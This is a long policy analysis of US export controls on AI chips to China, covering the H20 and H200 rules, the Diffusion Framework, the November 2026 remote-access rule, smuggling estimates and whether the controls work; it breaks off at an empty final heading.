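The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. It could therefore read a 50-gigabyte model 80 times a second and produce up to 80 tokens a second for a single user. The H100 could produce up to 67, although its TPP is more than six times as high. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each parameter for all of them after reading it once, so the H100's faster arithmetic becomes an advantage again. The H100 is also much better for training. Still, a rule based on TPP badly underestimates how useful the H20 is for running models.

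The December 2024 controls on HBM made it harder for Chinese companies to build chips with fast memory, but they didn't stop Nvidia from selling the H20, whose memory was already inside the package. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and any chip with similar memory or connection speeds. The Trump administration agreed to license the H20 a few months later. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) recounts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. In January 2026 memory speed became part of a published test for chip exports to China.

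### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

Chips above the 2023 limits still need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduces case-by-case review for China and Macau for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
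|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limits are just above the MI325X, which suggests that BIS chose the chips first and the numbers afterwards. An exporter has to meet several conditions:

- **Quantity.** The computing power it sends to China and Macau in the form of one chip model may be at most half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since that model's launch.
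- **American supply.** The exports must not delay any American order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment there before export. It may test a sample, which it selects itself.
- **Users.** The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, and these users must not get remote access either. The exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on customers, and list any planned remote users from China and seven other countries.
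- **Trained models.** A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

The rule covers only exports directly from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. The day after BIS issued the rule, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of the H200 and the MI325X. CNAS suggests this arrangement may be a way around the Constitution's ban on export taxes. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion, a quarter of the price of a million chips at $27,000 each. It adds that the tariff might not survive in court, though Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue.

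### How many chips the cap allows

CNAS starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s, H200s and related chips by the end of 2025. The H200 came out in 2024, and CNAS assumes that it accounts for about two million of the total. It then assumes that 85 per cent went to American users, because the United States had about that share of the world's AI compute outside China. The cap is half of the result:

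2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Including the MI325X brings the total to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. IFP's own analysis of sales data gives a range of 787,000 to one million H200s. No one outside the government can be more precise unless Nvidia discloses how many H200s it has sold and where.

IAPS expects the cap to rise at first by about 150,000 chips a quarter as American sales continue. That looks too high, because if Nvidia sold only 23,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2025, as IFP reports, the cap could have grown by about 10,000 at most. CNAS more plausibly expects it to stay roughly level because American buyers have switched to newer chips. But these estimates assume the government will approve only the two chips covered by the tariff. If it approved every eligible chip, including the H100, China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

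CNAS estimates that Chinese factories will produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, less than half the cap. But the cap has hardly mattered so far. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that very few H200s had reached China by July. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments in November after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter.

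### Can the government enforce the conditions?

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controls should change with technology and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that President Trump added that the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. Administration officials have long argued that the United States will win the AI race by selling its technology worldwide. On this view, American companies can keep their market share in China while the United States keeps the best hardware for itself.

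CNAS calls the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". Once a chip is in China, its buyer can pass it to someone else or rent it to a prohibited user over the internet. Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services, so CNAS thinks it unrealistic to expect a company such as Alibaba to screen out and report such users. IAPS adds that BIS can't turn off an H200 remotely. BIS could threaten to refuse future sales, but that would do little to deter a company that has already bought all the chips it needs.

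The promises about American supply are also hard to check, because foundries know how they allocate their capacity but have no incentive to report it. An American company whose order is late can complain to BIS, but it would have to show that exports caused the delay. Because TSMC and the HBM makers are already sold out, CNAS doubts that any exporter could honestly make the required promise about new production.

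These criticisms are convincing for everything that happens after the chips leave and for the promises about supply, but less convincing for the technical limits and the cap. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed before export, and BIS can compare an exporter's sales records with the number of chips it wants to send. These checks still depend on officials who are willing to apply them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The administration can also change the rule at any time.

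### Limiting quality or quantity

The 2022 and 2023 rules limit the performance of each chip but not how many weaker chips a country can buy. About seven H20s have the same TPP as one H100. The seven H20s need more electricity and networking, so the restriction still raises costs, but a buyer with enough money can make up much of the difference.

AI Frontiers argues that the United States should pay more attention to total compute. It puts the American advantage over China at about 10 to 1. Epoch AI's sales data suggest that the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a 10-to-1 advantage would give China 1.4 million. Another 900,000 H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s, would bring China to 2.3 million and reduce the advantage to about 6 to 1.

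A fixed number of chips would matter less over time. If American compute tripled in the following year while China added only the 390,000 that CNAS expects Chinese factories to produce, the American advantage would grow to about 16 to 1. But a rule that let China buy half as many of every new model as the United States would keep adding to China's stock, and the advantage could eventually fall towards 2 to 1. The percentage therefore matters less for the H200 than it would for newer chips.

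AI Frontiers proposes limiting both the quality and quantity of chips sold to China. American companies could sell chips about as good as the best that Chinese companies mass-produce, as long as the United States kept an advantage of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1 in total compute. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter version that would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

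A limit on chip quality is much easier to apply than a national ratio, because a laboratory can test a chip. To calculate the ratio, officials would have to know how many chips China has made, imported and smuggled, and how many still work. Even estimates of production differ widely. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Moolenaar proposes an annual estimate, so one mistake could open or close the market for a year, and the chips sold in that time would keep running for several more.

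Quantity is easier to limit at a single data centre. BIS did this in November 2026, when it set a threshold of 12 million combined TPP, or about 760 H100s, for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

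## Export rules for third countries and rented compute

Until November 2026, a Malaysian company could buy H100s without an American licence, while a company in Beijing could not. American law also generally allowed the Malaysian company to install the chips near Kuala Lumpur and rent them to the Beijing company over the internet. A developer can train a model on a distant cluster by sending it data and instructions, then downloading the finished weights.

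### Sale, diversion and remote access

A sale sends a chip to a buyer. Diversion means that a buyer passes the chip on to a person or country that could not lawfully have received it. In remote access, the chip stays where it is and the customer sends it work. American law has treated these quite differently:

| | Example | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | An exporter sends H100s to a Malaysian company | No licence needed | Licence needed |
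| Diversion | The Malaysian company sends the chips on to China without a licence | Illegal | Illegal |
| Remote access | The Malaysian company keeps the chips and rents them to a Chinese company | Generally legal | Licence needed above a certain amount |

A Chinese company can't avoid the controls by opening a branch in Malaysia. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever the company takes delivery. Country Group D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated this requirement in guidance on 31 May 2026, and its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) adds that the guidance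 also covers products that contain the chips.

BIS did not consider renting compute an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. In May 2025, BIS warned that selling chips to a cloud company could require a licence if the seller knew the company would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes, but ordinary commercial rental remained lawful.

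Chinese companies began renting access to restricted chips early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a speech recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. IST now calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to address resale and rental together by limiting how many chips most countries could have. BIS published the rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 15 January 2025. Heim's RAND paper on it came out the day before, so it could cover the rule's design but not its results. In the subtitle, Heim asks whether export controls can create a "U.S.-Led Global Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem".

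American companies designed nearly all the chips a frontier developer would want, and the government hoped to trade access to those chips for better security. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to the best models and large clusters to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

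The framework sorted the world into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close allies | Japan, Germany, Britain, Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates | Limited by quotas |
| Countries under an arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Almost none |

Each country in the middle tier had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

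790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s

A country could double its quota by signing a security agreement with the United States. Purchases of up to about 1,700 H100s per company each year did not count towards the quota, so the limit would hardly have affected universities and ordinary businesses. At 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, so a middle-tier country could have trained a capable model of its own. But its quota alone would not have let it host one of the largest clusters, such as xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025.

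Data-centre operators that the American government had approved as "validated end users" could build larger projects. They had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff screening, among other things. A company from a top-tier country could apply for universal status, which let it build in many countries without a separate licence each time. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI compute in top-tier countries and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. An operator with a million H100-equivalents could put up to 70,000 in India, for example. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. A company from a middle-tier country could apply for national status, which would have allowed it about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

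The quotas also limited remote access indirectly, since a country with few chips has few to rent to anyone.

The framework also controlled model weights, because limits on chips achieve little if a rival can copy the finished model. Exporting the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies from allied countries. Published weights were exempt. BIS planned to raise the threshold as published models improved, since there is little point in guarding a model no better than one anybody can download.

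### Objections and withdrawal

The tiers offended governments that considered themselves allies. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods are supposed to move freely among all of them. A company could have bought any number of chips for a site in Germany but would have needed part of a national quota to build across the border in Poland. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Fatih Oktay argued in The Diplomat's *Framework for AI Diffusion* that the rule would divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots" according to their willingness to side with the United States against China.

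Industry objected just as strongly. Nvidia and Oracle condemned the rule as a threat to American leadership, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. This danger was probably smaller in the short term than the companies suggested, because China could easily use all the AI chips its own factories make. The worry is more reasonable in the longer term, because a country that doubts it can keep buying American chips has good reason to look for another supplier, even one that can't deliver much yet.

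Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it, but it did not formally remove the framework for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster points out that this left companies unsure about the provisions that codified earlier BIS guidance. The November 2026 rule that removed the framework kept some of its provisions, including a licence exception for manufacturing AI chips.

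### Gulf deals and the American AI Exports Program

The administration's first replacement was a series of agreements with individual countries. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

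If a GB300 does about as much arithmetic as a B200, 35,000 of them equal roughly 80,000 H100s. Each company's authorisation was therefore larger than the framework's basic quota for a whole country over three years, though either company might have received more under the framework with national status. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 10 July 2026 that the Commerce Department had gone further and eased export controls for the Emirates.

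Negotiators can fit the conditions of such a deal to a particular site and buyer, which isn't possible with a worldwide quota. But the governments have published few of the conditions, so outsiders can't judge whether the security terms are stricter or looser than the framework's. A country's access also depends more on its relations with the current administration.

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to increase exports. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the Commerce Department chooses which ones to support with government financing and diplomacy. Exporters must still follow the ordinary licensing rules. The programme shares the framework's goal of a world that runs on American AI, but the framework would have pursued it by rationing chips.

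### The bills in Congress

Neither the Gulf deals nor the exports programme changed the legal status of remote access. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign users' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, senators from both parties sponsor the Senate version, and cloud companies would probably need stricter checks on foreign customers. The bill needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature to become law.

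American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* says such legislation would probably make it harder for adversaries to develop AI and military equipment, but would also probably limit innovation in the United States. One plausible reason is that foreign customers help pay for American cloud companies' data centres and might move to a provider that asks them for less information.

### The rule of November 2026

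On 16 November, without waiting for Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule, a type of regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls AI chips "super intelligence" chips throughout, because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents.

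Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. This applies wherever the data centre is and whether the access is direct or indirect. The rule does not treat renting itself as an export. BIS decides each licence application case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese companies from renting chips.

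"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. In a 90-day training run at 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. BIS therefore set the threshold far below the size of a frontier training cluster. A low threshold makes more sense for restricting inference than training, and BIS says it wants to restrict both for advanced models.

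The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. If linked data centres were counted separately, an operator could split a large cluster among several buildings and stay below the limit in each. The threshold appears to apply per facility, so it doesn't limit the total compute that one Chinese company rents from unrelated operators.

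An operator may also buy chips for one purpose and later find a Chinese customer for them. The rule covers this because export law counts a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item isn't moved. An operator that exceeds the threshold needs a licence whether or not it took part in the original purchase. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on a shopping site or social network, are exempt because BIS does not consider them a comparable threat.

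The rule also requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need the licence if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The Diffusion Framework also favoured American operators, and a Malaysian government that wants its own AI industry may well resent this preference.

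Data centres, foundries and chip exporters must check who their customers are, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from Macau or Country Group D:5. The danger for foundries is that a designer orders chips for a hidden customer, as Sophgo probably did for Huawei. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips now have fewer ways to rebut the presumption that their chips are controlled. Those countries have included Singapore and Malaysia since November.

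The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already rented a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator that continues without one may face restrictions on future chip purchases. Some shipments already in transit have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

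### Can companies comply and can BIS enforce it?

A company's liability often depends on what it "knows". In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. But a seller can check a buyer's owners much more easily than it can check the buyer's future customers. If a cloud company in Thailand rents chips to a reseller with clients in Shenzhen, the original exporter may have no reason to suspect anything. The cloud company is more likely to find out, and the rule rightly puts duties on it as well.

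The exemption for recommender systems will be especially hard to police. A company can use AI chips to rank videos and then use the same chips to train a language model. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, works on both. An operator would have to know what its customer is computing, but cloud companies usually promise not to look at that.

The new rule's treatment of existing contracts is likely to cause disputes. BIS had advised companies for years that providing cloud computing was not an export, and operators signed contracts and built data centres on that basis. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers. Operators must also obtain a licence within the 90 days, not just apply for one, so their compliance depends partly on how quickly officials process applications.

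BIS, which answers exporters' questions about the rule, apparently did not write it. It credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and ordering its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Treasury's involvement could be useful because it has long experience with financial sanctions, which also depend on tracing hidden ownership. But BIS has to process the licences and interpret the rule's unclear parts.

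American inspectors also have no general right to enter a data centre in another country. They need help from the local government, which may care more about attracting investment than about allowing inspections. The Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. These threats may encourage cooperation. Malaysia had already moved towards cooperation in July 2025, when it began to require permits for the export and transit of American AI chips.

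The new control on overseas data centres also does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not left the country. According to IST, the Remote Access Security Act is meant to clarify that American export controls can apply to some foreign access to computers in the United States.

### How many chips are smuggled?

Chinese companies that can rent chips lawfully have no need to smuggle them, so by restricting rentals, the new rule could increase demand for smuggled chips. Estimates of how many smuggled chips already reach China vary widely.

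Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling to China in a 2025 CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Using press investigations and other public evidence, they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. The true total is twice the known amount if reporters discover half of it, and twenty times as large if they discover a twentieth.

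The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion in restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. If the chips were mostly B200s, sold in servers at about $60,000 per chip, the total would be about 17,000, or nearly 70,000 a year at that rate. That falls within the CNAS range, but the price is a rough assumption and the three months may not have been typical.

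Criminal cases give a much lower number, but with much better evidence. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Such cases cover only what investigators have caught, so their totals are best treated as a minimum.

Nvidia's sales by country can be misleading evidence of chip smuggling. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18 per cent of the company's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but less than 2 per cent of its sales involved shipments to Singapore. Nvidia says many customers use Singapore for central invoicing and send the products elsewhere, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure smuggling. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. The later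 prosecutions make that claim untenable, though they don't show that Nvidia knew of the diversion.

All these numbers are for chips that physically reach China, so they exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Counting rented chips as smuggled would be a mistake, because renting them was mostly legal until November 2026.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a data-centre company in Singapore with affiliates elsewhere in Southeast Asia. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products and that American officials were investigating whether it helped Chinese companies get around the export controls.

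The investigation had begun in 2024, when the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while looking for diverted chips, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive at the time. Such an inspection can establish whether the chips are where they should be that day, but not who has been using them over the internet. Researchers have proposed technical methods of tracking chips partly because these visits are rare and brief.

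The Justice Department later asked the Commerce Department for the case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that a criminal investigation into suspected chip transfers to China was under way in November 2026 and that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List on 10 November.

That changed on 23 November, a week after BIS released the remote-access rule, when BIS filed a decision to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of AI chips, and notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it follows American and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting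 firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

BIS can list a company without proving a crime. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company poses a significant risk. This lets the government act before a trial, but it also makes the listing weak evidence that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The distinction between diversion and rental is crucial to the criminal case. Megaspeed broke the law if it knowingly sent controlled chips to China without a licence, but if Chinese customers only used its chips remotely, most of that business may have been legal at the time.

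The listing covers every item subject to American export rules, so it makes chips, spare parts and controlled software much harder to obtain. But it came about two years after the investigation began, and it does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has.

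## Whether the export controls achieve their aims

The export controls on AI chips have at least three aims. BIS first justified them in 2022 as a way to slow China's military. Many supporters care more about keeping American developers ahead in frontier AI, and presidents can use the controls to bargain with Beijing. People often use evidence about one aim to argue about another. A good Chinese chatbot, for example, doesn't show that the Chinese army has better weapons. IST adds that the United States still hasn't decided what it ultimately wants the controls to achieve.

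RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) argues that controls work only if they slow China significantly and give the United States time to strengthen its own lead, and concludes that they do neither. To pass such a test, the controls must reduce Chinese developers' compute, and compute must limit what those developers can do. Chinese factories must not soon make up the difference, and the gains must outweigh the harm to American companies and alliances.

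### Slowing the Chinese military

The evidence is weakest for the military aim. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) cites earlier RAND work to argue that most weapons don't use the kinds of chips the government restricts. Exceptions include supercomputers that model nuclear explosions.

The Chinese military also wants AI for command and control, surveillance and battlefield decisions. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* reports that scholars have found dozens of military tenders for tools built on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. IAPS concludes that chips sold to Chinese companies will help the military too. But the tenders show that the military could get useful models while the controls were in force. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a military unit needs only enough chips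 to run a model, far fewer than it takes to train one. Nobody knows how much better the military's tools would be without the controls.

In February 2026 RAND published a report on export controls for AI and drones. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), the report recommends that regulators concentrate on specialised military training data instead of widely available hardware. Pascal's *RAND’s message is bracing*, a machine-written summary, gives as a reason that the software that lets a drone fly itself often runs on chips below the control limits. Data on dodging enemy fire or flying without satellite navigation has few civilian uses, so restricting it would affect fewer businesses. Officials would still need to define military data and find a way to tell which models had been trained on it.

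### Does compute hold Chinese developers back?

In his May 2025 RAND commentary, Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. He argued that this wouldn't mean the controls had failed, and compared compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or serve many customers. In the same way, a country with less compute can concentrate it on one excellent model, but it will have fewer leading companies, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users.

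The prediction held up fairly well. According to Futurism, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025. In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7 per cent. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, also found that American models were still ahead but their lead had narrowed dramatically in 2025.

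By November 2026 the American lead was six to nine months, according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Wang also estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. These two numbers make a rough test possible. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, a developer with a seventh of the compute should be this far behind:

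log(7) ÷ log(6) ≈ 1.1 years

With a threefold yearly gain, the delay would be 1.8 years. The actual gap is shorter than either estimate. As Heim argues, a Chinese developer can put a larger share of its chips into one training run, which explains part of the difference.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) instead concludes from China's success that the controls rest on an outdated focus on hardware, since developers now improve models through more efficient algorithms. Its main example is DeepSeek, which made up for scarce chips with better memory management and synthetic data (training material written by a model). But American developers can use efficient methods too, and they have more chips to run them on. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly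 called access to compute its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper in December 2025.

Money also limits Chinese developers. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. McGuire replies that Chinese cloud companies spend so little mainly because they can't buy the chips. That explanation is plausible for Alibaba but less so for a startup that couldn't afford a large cluster anyway, so some of the gap would probably remain without the controls.

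Chatham House also argues that the AI race depends increasingly on who gets models into use, not just on who builds the best one. Heim agrees that wide use matters but thinks it favours the United States, because serving many people takes a lot of compute. Chinese developers partly get around this by publishing their models' weights, which lets companies elsewhere run the models on their own hardware. Bresnick (2026) observes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread in this way. China's shortage of compute therefore limits its influence abroad less than Heim expected.

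### What distillation does to the evidence

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves compute because another company has already carried out the long process of trial and error that taught the stronger model to answer well.

If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, their good benchmark scores are poor evidence that compute doesn't matter, because the scores partly reflect compute that American companies used. Distillation also weakens the controls, since restricting chips doesn't stop a company from copying a model's answers over the internet. Distillation is less useful for taking the lead, because the developer needs someone else's better model to learn from.

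Training data raises a similar problem. Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms build training data and sell it to Chinese developers. A Chinese model can therefore benefit from American work even if its developer never queries an American model.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that China is close to the frontier because it uses smuggled American chips, American chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the US government and American developers acted against all three. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result. If they do, it will be hard to tell whether the loss of chips or the loss of model outputs caused the delay. Separating the two effects would require a Chinese developer that lost access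 to only one of them.

Anthropic wants the government to tighten controls on compute and disrupt distillation, which it argues could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. It has a commercial interest in both measures because it competes with Chinese developers, just as Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips.

### How much compute the controls have kept from China

Estimates of the American advantage over China in total compute mostly fall between six and ten to one. Heim's commentary puts it at "roughly 10 times", but its chart gives the United States 77 per cent of the total and China 12 per cent, a ratio of 6.4 to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nine to one. The estimates vary partly because researchers differ on whether to count the chips that Chinese companies use in other countries.

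China would have had less compute than the United States even without the controls, so these ratios don't measure what the controls achieved. According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the controls. Epoch AI's import data suggest that China has received only about 10 per cent of the compute sold since 2022. If Chinese buyers had kept their old share, they might have more than twice as much compute as they do. This crude comparison probably overstates the effect, because Chinese companies might not have matched the enormous growth in American spending.

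The controls have kept less technology out of China than intended. CSIS (2025) quotes BIS's judgement that the weaker chips Nvidia sold under the 2022 rules gave China "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Heim describes Chinese companies on the Entity List that built physical bridges to neighbouring unlisted facilities so they could use the equipment there. Companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because news of the December 2024 restrictions had leaked that July.

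The largest known failure was at TSMC, which made about three million dies for Huawei through a front company. Heim estimates their combined computing power at a million H100s. Smuggling may have contributed a similar amount. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If that figure covers whole data centres, it corresponds to about 960,000 H100s, which would be well above most estimates of smuggling. Even so, the leaks were evidently large enough to matter, since China has perhaps two million H100-equivalents in total.

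### The H200 sales that mostly didn't happen

When President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025, McGuire calculated that three million of them would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could produce in any year until 2028 or 2029. The January 2026 rule then capped sales at about 890,000, according to IAPS.

IAPS estimates that sales up to the cap of 890,000 H200s would increase China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of fewer than 360,000 H200s, which is close to what CNAS expects Chinese factories to make in 2026. IAPS therefore seems to compare the sales with one year's new supply rather than all the chips China already has. If China had between 1.4 and 2 million H100-equivalents at the start of the year, the sales would add roughly 45 to 65 per cent, which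 is still a large increase, especially if a few companies got most of the chips. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as xAI's Colossus 2 had in March 2026, and that 100,000 could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month.

Actual sales were much smaller. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, Chinese customs officials said in January 2026 that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country, although BIS had issued licences. The Chinese government told technology companies to halt their orders. It later let a few of them import some chips, but used informal guidance to limit the number.

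Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of chips in one quarter before its November halt. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s, a tenth of the cap and only around 5 per cent of China's existing compute. Most of the predicted effects of H200 sales therefore remain untested, in large part because of the Chinese government.

McGuire considers China's earlier refusal of Nvidia's weaker H20 almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But when the United States offered a better chip, Beijing still restricted it. This fits better with Howell's explanation that the government wants companies to use Chinese chips, which it sees as the safest source in the long run. IST points out that Beijing can also make imports conditional on buying domestic chips.

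### Can Chinese factories fill the gap?

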